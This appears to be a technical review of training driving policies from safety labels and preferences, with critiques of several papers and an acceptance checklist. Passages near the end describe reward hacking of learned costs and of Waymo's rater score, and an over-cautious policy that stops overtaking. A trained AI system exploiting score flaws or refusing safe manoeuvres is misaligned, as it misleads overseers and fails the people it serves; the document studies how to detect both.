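An earlier method called SIM uses the labels more simply, imitating good trajectories and steering away from bad ones without fitting a cost. SIM and RLSF were compared on Point Circle, in which a robot circles inside a boundary, and each label covered a whole trajectory. SIM broke the rule in 35.2 per cent of steps and earned a return (total reward) of 22.3. RLSF broke it in 1.9 per cent and earned 36.4, even though it had labels for only about 890 trajectories and SIM had a label for every one.

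### Lane changes, a blocked road and an overtake

The reward in Driver is ten points per unit of distance along the road, minus 1 point for leaving the road, driving backwards or straying from the centre of the lane, and minus 100 points for a collision. Plain PPO trained on this reward alone. PPO-Lagrangian also received the script's true cost function, while RLSF learned the cost from the script's labels. Each method had six training runs.

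Chirra and colleagues report that RLSF was about as safe as PPO-Lagrangian and had far fewer violations than plain PPO. They give the driving results only as learning curves. They plot returns on a scale set by plain PPO and a random policy, but the formula is misprinted. As written, $(r-r_{PPO})/(r-r_{random})$ gives plain PPO a score of 0. They presumably plotted $(r-r_{random})/(r_{PPO}-r_{random})$, which gives it 1.

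Plain PPO did poorly, as fixed penalties again failed to produce safe driving, though heavier penalties might have narrowed the gap. The comparison with PPO-Lagrangian is more informative because it suggests that learning the cost from labels did little harm to safety. However, the violation rate is computed with the script's own cost function, which has no rule about clear road, so in the two-lane scenario a policy can pull out much too late and move back in just outside the minimum distance without a violation.

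### Using the learned cost on another robot

Reusing a learned cost function on another vehicle could save the expense of new labels. Chirra and colleagues learned a cost function while training Point, a simulated robot that is easy to control, then used it unchanged to train Doggo, which has four legs. They left the robot's speed and acceleration out of the cost network, so its only inputs were sensor readings of the goal, the boundaries and the obstacles. They averaged the results over three training runs.

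| Task | Cost used to train Doggo | Return | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | True cost | 2.69 | 0.63% of steps |
| Circle | Learned with Point | 2.00 | 0.18% of steps |
| Goal, limit of 40 | True cost | 1.45 | Cost of 40.9 |
| Goal, limit of 40 | Learned with Point | 1.20 | Cost of 37.3 |

The transferred cost kept Doggo at least as safe as the true cost did, but Doggo earned 26 per cent less return on Circle and 17 per cent less on Goal. The test also used a robot that could barely do either task. For comparison, the best Point runs with the true cost earned returns of 45 on Circle and 26 on Goal.

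For road vehicles, the cost function should take at least the vehicle's speed and braking ability as inputs, along with the gap. At 25 metres per second, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 39 metres, while a lorry that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 62.5. A cost function that uses only the gap would assign both vehicles the same cost at the same gap. The training data should also include labels from both.

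### Cautious and aggressive lane changes

Feedback can also replace a hand-written reward. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Lane Changing of Autonomous Vehicles*, did this in SUMO, a traffic simulator. They first trained a policy with a hand-written reward, which deducted 10 for a collision and 1 for each lane change. They then showed people 6,000 sets of clips of its driving. Some raters preferred conservative lane changes and others aggressive ones. A small recurrent network, an LSTM, learned a reward from each group's answers, and PPO fine-tuned the policy on that reward.

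The two policies learned to drive differently. When a stationary car blocked the lane, the aggressive policy made 49.1 per cent more lane changes within 40 metres of the car ahead than the original policy did, and the conservative policy made 6.7 per cent more from further away. In moving traffic, the increases were 27.4 per cent for the aggressive policy and 35.5 per cent for the conservative one. Wang and colleagues chose 40 metres because it separated the two groups' answers, so these figures measure whether each policy learned its raters' preferences. The paper doesn't report collision rates for either policy.

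Distance alone is also a poor measure of caution. With the car ahead at its top speed of 72 km/h, the ego vehicle would close a 40-metre gap in 18 seconds at 80 km/h but in 3 seconds at 120 km/h.

The raters also tended to skip clips with abnormal lane changes or possible collisions, so the learned reward had few examples of danger. It then replaced the hand-written reward, including the collision penalty. Wang and colleagues reduced the risk by freezing most of the original network and using a standard car-following formula to prevent rear-end collisions. But the policy's inputs describe only the nearest vehicles ahead and the average traffic in each lane, not cars approaching from behind. This omission did little harm in the simulation, where every other vehicle was slower, but it would be dangerous on a real highway, whichever group of raters' feedback had trained the policy.

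### TrajHF

Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used a much larger planner, along with recorded driving from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, where several of them work. Their method, TrajHF, starts with a diffusion model that turns random noise into a four-second path in ten steps. They pretrained this model on up to six million samples of ordinary driving.

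The researchers first tried to find examples of driving style by hand, but this was too slow, so they used records of drivers taking over from the system, sorted into six classes such as "too aggressive" and "too conservative". They used these takeovers to define rules or train models that found similar situations in other recordings. Software marked the frames where the speed or direction began to change, and people checked a random sample. The resulting set had 4,489 clips and 78,041 frames of aggressive driving.

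The reward measures how close the planned path is to the path the human drove, both on average and at the end point. The human feedback mostly determines which recordings the policy imitates, and no network is trained to predict people's preferences.

Training uses an algorithm called GRPO, which compares several paths for the same scene:

$$A_k=\frac{r_k-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}$$

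Here $r_k$ is the reward of path *k* and $A_k$ is its advantage. If four paths have rewards of −1, −2, −2 and −3, their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the first path more likely and the last less likely. TrajHF compares eight paths at a time and adds a small penalty for forgetting the original model's behaviour. (As printed, the GRPO term lacks the minus sign it needs in a loss that training minimises.)

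Five professional annotators compared the fine-tuned model with the original on 199 clips, without knowing which model had produced which path. They judged the fine-tuned model at least as good at matching the requested style 75.2 per cent of the time. Ordinary supervised training on the same data reached 65.3 per cent. These figures include ties, so they don't show how often the annotators preferred the fine-tuned model. Li and colleagues had also picked clips in which the original model was far from the desired style.

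The fine-tuned model produced a narrower range of paths. On the preference test set, the average distance between its paths and the human's fell from 1.49 to 1.12, but the distance between its closest path and the human's rose from 0.77 to 0.88. That matters if another program later has to choose a safe path from among them.

There is little evidence that the aggressive model is safe. In one example, the original model follows cyclists or pedestrians while a vehicle approaches in the opposite lane. The fine-tuned model moves into that lane to pass them. Li and colleagues cite a PDM score of 94.0 on NAVSIM as evidence that TrajHF respects safety constraints. But that result appears to come from a model without the preference fine-tuning, since they did not use Li Auto's data for it. That model also chose its path from 100 candidates.

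### DriveDPO

In *DriveDPO*, Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to make a planner safer without human raters. Their feedback combines the PDM score with closeness to the human driver's path. Closeness alone is a poor measure of safety because it penalizes errors in opposite directions equally. If the car in front brakes suddenly, stopping two metres later than the human did may cause a crash, while stopping two metres earlier is usually harmless.

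The planner chooses from 8,192 fixed paths, which come from grouping recorded human driving. Training first gives each path *a* a target probability:

$$p(a)\propto \text{Sim}(a)^{0.1}\times \text{PDM}(a)$$

Sim is the similarity between a path and the human driver's path, scaled so that the values for all 8,192 paths add up to 1. If one path has a similarity of 0.02 and a PDM score of 0.2, and another has 0.01 and 0.9, the second gets about four times the target probability. A path with a PDM score of 0 gets none. Scoring every path for all 103,000 training samples produces about 844 million scores, more than any team of human raters could supply.

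The second stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preferences without first fitting a reward. For each scene, the planner samples 1,024 paths. The preferred path *w* is the one with the highest target probability. The rejected path *l* is the one closest to the human's among those with a PDM score below 0.3. The loss is

$$L=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_{ref}(w)}-\log\frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_{ref}(l)}\right]\right)$$

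where $\pi_{ref}$ is the planner before this stage, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and β controls how far training may move from the old planner. This is the Bradley-Terry model with β times the change in a path's log probability in place of its reward.

A planner trained by imitation is most likely to err by producing a path that looks human but is unsafe, so it makes sense to reject such paths. The table shows the NAVSIM scores, all out of 100.

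| Training | Avoiding at-fault collisions | Staying on the road | Progress | Time to collision | PDM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human path only | 97.6 | 91.2 | 77.5 | 92.9 | 82.5 |
| PDM score only | 95.3 | 97.3 | 85.9 | 88.7 | 87.2 |
| Both | 97.9 | 97.3 | 84.0 | 93.6 | 88.8 |
| Both, then DPO | 98.5 | 98.1 | 84.3 | 94.8 | 90.0 |
| Recorded human drivers | 100.0 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 94.8 |

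The planner trained on the PDM score alone made the most progress of the four but had the worst collision and time-to-collision scores. Adding the human path corrected much of this, and DPO further improved every safety measure. The full planner still caused a collision in at least 180 of roughly 12,000 test scenes.

(The paper's text overstates the effect of choosing rejected paths carefully. It claims 0.9 and 1.2 points over simply rejecting the lowest-scoring path, but by the paper's own figures the gains were 0.4 and 0.7. The larger numbers are gains over having no DPO stage.)

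DriveDPO's main weakness is that it trains and tests on the same score, so it inherits that score's mistakes. In the earlier example of a pedestrian who steps into the road and back out, the near miss scored 0.58 and braking hard scored 0.50. Because 0.58 is above the 0.3 cut-off, DPO would never reject the near miss, which could even become the preferred path.

Shang and colleagues also tested the planner on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 simulated routes on which the car's decisions affect what happens next. It completed 30.62 per cent of them without a violation, against 30.00 per cent for the best competitor in the comparison, a difference of about one route. They didn't test the planner on Bench2Drive without DPO, so the result doesn't show how much the preferences helped.

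### Poutine and AutoVLA

Some teams have trained planners on Waymo's human ratings. Xu and colleagues compare three that build on the same family of vision-language models and write out their reasoning before they plan a path. The planners' scores on WOD-E2E are Rater Feedback Scores, out of 10.

| Planner | Training data | Reward in reinforcement learning | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | WOD-E2E and CoVLA | Rater Feedback Score | 7.986 |
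| HMVLM | WOD-E2E | No reinforcement learning | 7.736 |
| AutoVLA | WOD-E2E, nuPlan and nuScenes | Closeness to the recorded path | 7.556 |

Poutine's lead over AutoVLA may not come from the human ratings, because the two planners also differ in their training data and in how they learned to write their reasoning. HMVLM beat AutoVLA without any reinforcement learning, so factors other than the reward matter. Even Swin-Trajectory, a much smaller planner, scored 7.543. A fair test would be to train Poutine twice, changing only the reward.

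Poutine was also trained on the Rater Feedback Score, the measure used to rank it. The 1,437 public human ratings are far fewer than DriveDPO's automatic scores, and the planner may learn nothing from some of the rated scenes. Poutine uses GRPO, like TrajHF, and the Rater Feedback Score has a floor of 4. If the reward keeps that floor and every sampled path is far from the rated ones, all the paths score 4 and their advantages are zero, even if one path hits a pedestrian and another stops in time.

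These papers offer little evidence of what carmakers do with feedback in cars on the road. Li Auto's researchers describe a way of finding useful takeovers, but they tested the result on recordings and don't say whether customers' cars use it. Waymo published its ratings for a research challenge, but that doesn't show whether it trains its own cars on similar ratings.

### Learning from a takeover

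A takeover gives more information than a rating because the person also demonstrates what to do instead. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) gets more training signal from each takeover by also applying it to situations the car was about to reach.

Once a second, the policy proposes an action, and the simulator predicts where the car would go if it held that action for ten steps, or one second. A person sees the predicted path as a line of dots on the screen. If it looks bad, they take over with a gamepad for the next second. At each of the ten steps in that second, the method stores the person's action as an example to copy. It also predicts the next four states under the policy's action, and records a preference for the person's action over the policy's in the current state and in each of the four predicted states. One second of human driving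 produces 10 examples and 50 preferences.

The policy trains on both at once. One part of the loss makes it copy the person's actions, and the other works like DPO but without a reference policy.

Five students with driving licences and video game experience took part, using the MetaDrive simulator. Each training run took 10,000 steps, or about 12 minutes, and the person was in control for 29 per cent of the steps. The table shows how the policies then drove on new roads without help.

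| Method | Steps driven by a person | Reached the destination | Average share of route completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying recorded human driving | 20,000 | 0% | 16% |
| Thrifty-DAgger, which asks for help | 3,200 | 45% | 62% |
| PVP, an earlier takeover method | 4,900 | 46% | 71% |
| Predictive Preference Learning | 2,900 | 76% | 90% |
| Human driver | – | 95% | 98% |

This is a large improvement for so little human effort. Further tests, with a trained driving policy in place of the human, showed that preferences are useful when added to demonstrations but work poorly alone. The full method succeeded 81 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for only copying demonstrations and 4 per cent for only using preferences.

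The method assumes that an action that is right now will also be right a moment later. A driver who steers left around a parked car soon has to straighten up, so applying the leftward steering too far ahead would teach the policy to cross the road. Cai and colleagues express the trade-off as a bound on how much worse the policy is than the human:

$$J(\pi_{human})-J(\pi)=O\big(\sqrt{\epsilon+\delta_{pref}}+\delta_{dist}\big)$$

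*J* is the expected total reward and ε is the remaining training error. Looking further ahead reduces $\delta_{dist}$, the mismatch between the states in the preference data and those the policy visits, but it increases $\delta_{pref}$, the error from reusing an action where it no longer fits. In MetaDrive, looking four steps ahead worked best.

One second of warning is enough to keep a car from clipping a barrier, but too little to judge an overtake. If the ego vehicle pulls out with an oncoming car 400 metres away, the collision is still 8 seconds off, so the dots look safe. Cai and colleagues also tested a simpler predictor that treats all other vehicles as stationary, and its success rate was 78 per cent, close to the full simulator's 81. In an overtake, though, treating the oncoming car as stationary would remove the danger from the prediction.

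The participants were told to take over if a path looked unsafe, illegal or different from what they wanted. A takeover because the car was driving too slowly therefore counts as much as one that prevents a crash. Asking participants for their reason after each takeover would separate the unsafe cases from the rest, and the unsafe cases could then also be used to train a cost function.

### Training on stored driving

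A team with many rated clips but no good simulator may want to train without any new driving. For pairs of stored segments, it could ask whether each segment is safe and, if both are, which is better, as Kazantzidis and colleagues did for their racing game. A safe segment would always count as better than an unsafe one from the same situation.

The policy can learn from these pairs directly, by making the actions in the better segment more likely and those in the worse one less likely. This avoids fitting a separate reward and cost, whose errors could add up over a long drive. But it brings back the credit assignment problem, because training also discourages the harmless steps in an unsafe segment.

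Recorded driving also can't show what the policy will do after its own mistakes. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, a policy trained to copy 20,000 steps of recorded human driving never reached its destination, while one trained with 2,900 steps of well-timed takeovers usually did. Adding unsafe examples to the recordings should help, but only with mistakes that someone has already made and labelled. DriveDPO partly avoids this problem by scoring thousands of possible paths in each recorded scene, although every scene still starts where a human driver had put the car.

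### A limit or a preference

The designer can state how much danger is acceptable when using a limit, but with preferences that amount depends on settings unrelated to safety.

The car behind the lorry shows the difference. The patient overtake averages 1 unsafe step and the cut-in averages 6. Suppose raters prefer the patient overtake 88 per cent of the time, and the starting policy does each equally often. If DPO fits these answers exactly, the new odds of a patient overtake are

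$$\frac{\pi(\text{patient})}{\pi(\text{cut in})}=\frac{\pi_{ref}(\text{patient})}{\pi_{ref}(\text{cut in})}\times\left(\frac{0.88}{0.12}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Even when the raters give the same answers, how often the trained policy cuts in depends on β and on the starting policy. With β = 1, it still cuts in 12 per cent of the time and averages 0.88 × 1 + 0.12 × 6 = 1.6 unsafe steps, above the limit of 1. With β = 0.1, it almost never cuts in. If the starting policy had cut in 90 per cent of the time, the trained policy would still do so 55 per cent of the time with β = 1.

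The DPO loss can also fall while the preferred path becomes less likely. If the probability of the preferred path drops from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent and that of the rejected path drops from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent, the loss falls. The lost probability could go to a path that nobody compared, which may be worse than both. Shang and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping the first-stage target, which covers all 8,192 paths, in the loss during DPO.

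| | Limit on a learned cost | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Safe or unsafe | Which is better |
| Designer's choice | How many unsafe steps to allow | How far to move from the starting policy |
| Driving during training | New rollouts in a simulator | None, if paths or recordings are available to compare |
| What a good result means | Few unsafe steps on average, if the learned cost is right | Better paths have become more likely than worse ones |

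It therefore makes sense to set a limit on danger and use preferences to choose between safe ways of driving. A planner could do this by discarding every path that is unsafe according to the learned cost and applying preferences to the rest. If no paths remain, it needs a fallback that doesn't depend on raters' preferences, such as braking in its lane.

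## Checking whether the trained policy is safe

A policy can stay below its cost threshold and still drive badly, because the threshold applies to the learned cost. It may avoid safe manoeuvres because their learned cost is too high, or rely on dangerous ones because their learned cost is too low. It may also fail in unfamiliar traffic, or do well on average but drive terribly on a few trips. These failures have different symptoms, so a test that catches one can easily miss another.

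### A car that never overtakes

If a policy avoids a manoeuvre because the cost network wrongly marks it as unsafe, raters get no examples with which to correct the mistake. Chirra and colleagues suspect that this loop contributed to the over-caution they saw with a feedback buffer that held only about two rounds of labels. For example, an untrained policy might make both safe and reckless overtakes, and stop overtaking because the cost network marks them all as unsafe. Two rounds later, the buffer would contain no overtakes, so the network's estimate would depend on other situations it treats as similar. Novelty sampling may not help, because the printed algorithm never lowers its counts. An overtake could still count as familiar after its label has left the buffer, in which case the evaluator would not see another one. A larger buffer would prevent the network from forgetting those labels,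 but it would not stop the policy from avoiding overtakes. The experiment doesn't show how much forgetting and avoidance each contributed to the over-caution.

The obvious sign of an overcautious policy is a car that stays behind a lorry when the road ahead is empty. Another is a learned cost close to the threshold when raters find little wrong. With a threshold of 1, a learned cost of 0.9 and a rated cost of 0.1 suggest that most of the steps classified as unsafe are safe.

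A car that never overtakes has no bad overtakes, so a low violation rate won't reveal the problem. The team should count the manoeuvres and report violations per overtake as well as per trip. The learned cost function can also be tested on overtakes that don't come from the policy, so the team can have a scripted driver overtake in the simulator with plenty of room, say 800 metres of clear road when 500 would do. If raters approve 95 of 100 such overtakes and the cost function marks 60 of them as unsafe, the cost function is wrong, and the raters' labels can be added to its training data.

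### Dangers that the learned cost misses

Suppose a cost network classifies 200 gaps in traffic, 100 of which are too small to enter safely. Its only mistakes are two small gaps that it marks as safe, so it is 99 per cent accurate. A driver who chose at random among the 102 gaps marked as safe would enter a dangerous one about 2 per cent of the time. But the policy is trained to make progress. If a tighter gap lets it change lanes sooner, the two dangerous gaps earn the most reward of the 102, and training pushes the policy towards them.

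*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey on testing language models, recommends checking for this problem, usually called reward hacking, whenever training optimises an imperfect score. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to hack Waymo's Rater Feedback Score. The score compares positions only at 3 and 5 seconds, so a path could swerve towards a cyclist at 4 seconds without lowering its score. It also takes the best match among three rated paths, so a planner can learn to copy whichever highly rated path is easiest to match.

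Lu and colleagues trained a planner on 338 rated scenes and kept 100 for testing. They trained it with a modified score that checked the path every second and blended the three ratings, but tested it with the standard score. In one version, for each scene, they compared only paths that followed the same predicted manoeuvre. That version's score on the training scenes kept rising, to 8.156, while its score on the test scenes peaked at 7.864 and then fell. They call this the standard signature of reward hacking.

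It could just as well be ordinary overfitting to 338 scenes. A planner that exploits a flaw in the formula should also do well on new scenes, because the same formula scores them. For the same reason, we can't tell from the test whether the extra checks made the paths safer. Adding them without the blending left the test score almost unchanged, at 7.965 against 7.990, but the standard score doesn't cover what happens at 4 seconds.

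The main version's score rose from 7.696 to 8.211 on the test scenes. If the paper's "full-split" scores cover all 438 scenes, the gain on the training scenes was about 1.5 points, nearly three times as large. Lu and colleagues also used the test scenes to choose which saved version of the planner to report, so these scenes weren't a fully independent test. The planner's score is higher than the 8.13 for the human drivers' own paths, but people would have to rate the planner's paths to find out whether it drives better than the humans did.

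The same goes for a policy trained on a learned cost. High accuracy on old labels is little comfort, because those labels mostly describe how earlier policies drove. A better test has three parts:

- **A random sample.** Run the final policy on new trips and have raters judge randomly chosen clips without seeing the learned cost. If they reject 3 per cent of the clips that the cost function calls safe, compared with 0.5 per cent in early rounds, training has probably moved the policy towards the cost function's mistakes.
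- **A search for exploits.** Have raters also judge the clips in which the policy gained the most progress at a learned cost of 0. These give no overall rate, but they are where missed dangers are most likely.
- **A closed loophole.** If raters find that the policy pulls out with too little clear road, add a rule against it, retrain and test again. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends reporting whether the behaviour persists after such a change.

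Once the team trains on these labels, it needs new ones for the next test.

### Different roads and different drivers

A policy's violation rate can change with the mix of traffic, even if the policy drives the same way in each kind. Suppose 0.1 per cent of its lane changes are unsafe in light traffic and 2 per cent in dense traffic. If 90 per cent of the lane changes in the test are in light traffic and the rest in dense traffic, the overall rate is 0.29 per cent. In a rush hour when 80 per cent are in dense traffic, it is 1.62 per cent. This calculation is optimistic, because the rates for light and dense traffic may also rise in a city with narrower lanes or more cyclists.

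Waymo's dataset allows a limited test of how a planner drives in cities it wasn't trained on. Xu and colleagues took most of the scenes from three cities, and the remaining cities appear only in the test set. An average over the whole test set could still hide a failure in those cities. If one-tenth of the test scenes come from new cities and a planner scores 6 in those and 8 elsewhere, its average is 7.8. Separate scores for each city would show the difference.

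Other drivers' reactions may matter more than the map. If every simulated driver brakes to let the ego vehicle in, the policy can learn to cut in and rely on them to brake. The team can run the same scenes with drivers who brake after one second, two seconds or not at all. If violations rise sharply when the drivers stop yielding, the policy isn't ready for real traffic. Raters should also check the learned cost in each new condition, since a gap that was safe on a dry road may still get a cost of 0 in rain, when it may no longer be safe.

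### When a good planned path becomes bad driving

An open-loop test scores one planned path of a few seconds and then starts again from where the human driver was, so the planner's errors don't accumulate. If a planner drifts towards the next lane at 5 centimetres per second, each four-second path ends only 20 centimetres off. In a closed-loop test, where the car continues from wherever the planner has taken it, the same drift would put it 1.5 metres off after half a minute.

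*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results on the open-loop benchmark NAVSIM with results on the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive, using Spearman's rank correlation. This correlation is 1 when two measures rank planners in the same order, −1 when the orders are opposite and around 0 when they are unrelated.

| Open-loop measure | Planners | Correlation with closed-loop Driving Score |
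|---|---|---|
| PDM score | 8 | 0.90 |
| Progress | 8 | 0.83 |
| Staying on the road | 8 | 0.71 |
| Time to collision | 8 | 0.59 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 8 | 0.45 |
| Distance from the recorded path | 7 | −0.36 |

A useful distance measure would have a correlation near −1, since a smaller distance is supposed to be better. (The ranks in the paper's own table give −0.14 instead of −0.36, which makes distance look even less useful.)

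The correlation of 0.90 for the PDM score is encouraging, but it is based on only eight planners. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 0.98, and for the collision measure it runs from −0.37 to 0.88. The collision scores also lie within two points of each other, which is too close to distinguish the planners well. Wang and colleagues mention that the same planner's Driving Score can vary by about 5 points between runs.

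A more basic problem is that the Driving Score mixes safety with progress along the route. It multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. A car that finishes the route but hits a pedestrian scores 50, the same as a car that stops safely halfway. A measure can therefore predict the Driving Score well without predicting crashes.

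SafeDrive had the best collision score on NAVSIM and the third-best PDM score, but it came fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ranking to excessive caution, which they say led to penalties for slow driving. That explanation doesn't fit their data very well. SafeDrive had the third-highest progress score, above two planners that beat it in closed-loop driving, and the version of Bench2Drive used for this comparison reports slow driving separately from the Driving Score.

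The PDM score may overstate DriveDPO's driving ability, because Shang and colleagues trained DriveDPO on that score. DriveDPO has a higher PDM score (90.0) than Hydra-NeXt (88.6) and VADv2 (89.3), but its Driving Score is 62.0, compared with 73.9 for Hydra-NeXt and 76.2 for VADv2. Wang and colleagues had no PDM score for DriveDPO in their table and left it out of their correlation. Adding it lowers the correlation from 0.90 to 0.85. The planners differ in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that training on the PDM score caused the gap.

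Comparing versions of one planner removes most of those differences. *iPad* (2025) tested 20 saved versions from one planner's training and found that the open-loop collision and time-to-collision scores correlated negatively with closed-loop results. The paper suggests this is because the recorded traffic doesn't react. Chance may also have played a part, since the versions were saved after training had stabilised and probably differed little.

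*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test with traffic that reacts. The closed-loop test should count more for lane changes and overtakes, because their outcome depends so much on how other drivers respond. An open-loop score can still quickly rule out bad planners.

### What an average can hide

In tests by Low and colleagues, RLSF's average cost on Hopper was 20.4, below the limit of 25, but the standard deviation across training runs was 44.2. If every run had stayed between 0 and 25, the standard deviation could not have exceeded about 13, so at least one run must have far exceeded the limit. TraCeS had a similar average of 17.1, with a standard deviation of 4.7.

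The same thing can happen between trips. Suppose one policy has exactly one unsafe step on every trip, while another has none on 990 trips and 100 on each of the other ten. Both average 1. A tail-risk constraint tells them apart by limiting the average over the worst trips, known as the conditional value at risk (CVaR):

$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C)=\min_{\nu}\left\{\nu+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(C-\nu,\,0)]}{1-\alpha}\right\}$$

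Here *C* is the total cost of a trip, and α = 0.95 selects the worst 5 per cent of trips. The best value of ν is a cost that only those trips exceed. The result is 1 for the first policy. The second policy's worst 50 trips include all ten bad ones, so its result is (10 × 100)/50 = 20. Only the first policy meets a limit of 5. In training, a Lagrangian method can penalise only the part of each trip's cost above ν and update ν between rounds.

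A tail-risk constraint has two weaknesses here. It needs many trips, because a batch of 100 has only five in its worst 5 per cent. And if the learned cost misses a danger, a trip with that danger won't appear among the worst.

The safety measure also can't distinguish a crash from any other unsafe step when every unsafe step has a cost of 1. In Driver, a collision ends the episode, so a car that tailgates for 20 steps has a cost of 20, while one that crashes on its second unsafe step has a cost of 2. The collision loses 100 points of reward, but the crash still scores ten times better than the tailgating on the safety measure.

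One remedy is to weight each violation by severity, for example 1 for a near miss and 1,000 for a collision. For collisions, the weight could increase with the square of the impact speed, so a crash at 30 metres per second would count nine times as much as one at 10. Low and colleagues suggest severity levels as future work. But weights again set an exchange rate between violations. With these numbers, one collision counts the same as 1,000 near misses, so a policy could trade one for the other.

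Separate limits avoid that trade-off, but an acceptable collision rate is too low to measure during training. If the limit is one collision per 100,000 trips, nearly every batch will contain no collisions, even if the policy exceeds the limit tenfold. It seems better to train with a separate limit on severe near misses, such as those that force someone to brake at more than 6 m/s², and to test for collisions after training.

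### How much a clean test proves

If the true chance of an unsafe event is *p* per rollout, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent rollouts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a test of 1,000 rollouts has no unsafe events, the upper bound on the true event rate is 0.3 per cent. If the true rate were any higher, a test with no events would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 rollouts with no events. A test with a few events is still useful, but its bound is higher.

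| Unsafe events in 1,000 rollouts | Observed rate | Upper bound, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.47% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.63% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 1.05% |

The calculation is simple, but it is also easy to misuse:

- **Repeated scenes.** If the 1,000 rollouts start from only ten scenes, and the scene almost decides the outcome, the test has closer to ten independent results. The bound is then 26 per cent.
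- **Rare manoeuvres.** If only 50 of the rollouts include an overtake, the bound for overtakes is 5.8 per cent.
- **Missed events.** If raters notice 80 per cent of unsafe events, whatever the kind, the bound rises from 0.30 to 0.37 per cent.
- **Retraining.** A clean result applies to the policy that drove. If the team retrains it after a failure and reruns the same scenes, the result says little about new ones.

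The same reasoning applies to road tests, with miles in place of rollouts. Kalra and Paddock did this calculation in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. American traffic had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A self-driving car would have to cover 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

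A good car could fail this test. A car exactly as safe as the average driver would be involved in three deaths on average over that distance, so it would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing. A car ten times safer would pass 74 per cent of the time.

### Making rare dangers common

A simulator can shorten the test by making dangerous behaviour more frequent and then correcting the measured crash rate for the change. Suppose the driver being overtaken accelerates in one of every 10,000 overtakes, and the policy crashes in 10 per cent of those cases and never otherwise. Its true crash rate is then one in 100,000, and a thousand ordinary overtakes would almost certainly include no crashes.

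If the simulated driver accelerates half the time instead, 1,000 overtakes produce about 50 crashes. Each crash then counts only as much as its scene's real frequency divided by its frequency in the test:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\mathbb{1}[\text{crash}_i], \qquad w_i=\frac{P_{road}(\text{scene}_i)}{P_{test}(\text{scene}_i)}.$$

Here each weight is (1/10,000)/(1/2) = 0.0002, and the estimate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, or one in 100,000. Ordinary testing would need about five million overtakes to produce 50 crashes. This method is called importance sampling.

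The saving depends on assumptions that the test can't check. If drivers really accelerate in one overtake out of 1,000, the true crash rate is ten times the estimate. If the simulator never hides a motorcyclist behind the lorry, the estimate leaves out those crashes, however common they are. The simulated drivers also have to brake and swerve as real ones would.

Adversarial traffic tests train the other drivers to cause crashes. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the resulting crash rate doesn't estimate the real one unless each situation is weighted by how likely it is in ordinary traffic. The adversaries also need limits, because even a safe policy can't always avoid a driver that is trying to hit it. After retraining the policy, the team should train new adversaries, since the old ones learned to exploit the previous version.

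### An acceptance checklist

A team could use the following list to check a policy trained on trajectory feedback before moving from simulation to supervised road tests. The team should set the pass marks before seeing any results.

1. **Freeze the policy.** Test the exact version that will drive, on scenes that played no part in training or in choosing that version.
2. **Check that it drives.** It should overtake and change lanes in most scenes where raters agree that this is safe.
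3. **Get fresh labels.** At least two raters judge random clips of its driving. Report how often they reject what the learned cost approves.
4. **Look for exploits.** Raters also judge the clips with the most progress at zero learned cost.
5. **Change the traffic.** Run closed-loop tests with denser traffic and less courteous drivers, and report each condition separately.
6. **Look past the average.** Report the worst 1 per cent of trips, and count collisions separately from near misses.
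7. **Give upper bounds.** State the bound for each manoeuvre, along with the number of independent scenes behind it.
8. **List the assumptions.** For accelerated tests, write down which dangers the simulator includes and how common each one is on the road.
9. **Start again after retraining.** Use new scenes and new labels.
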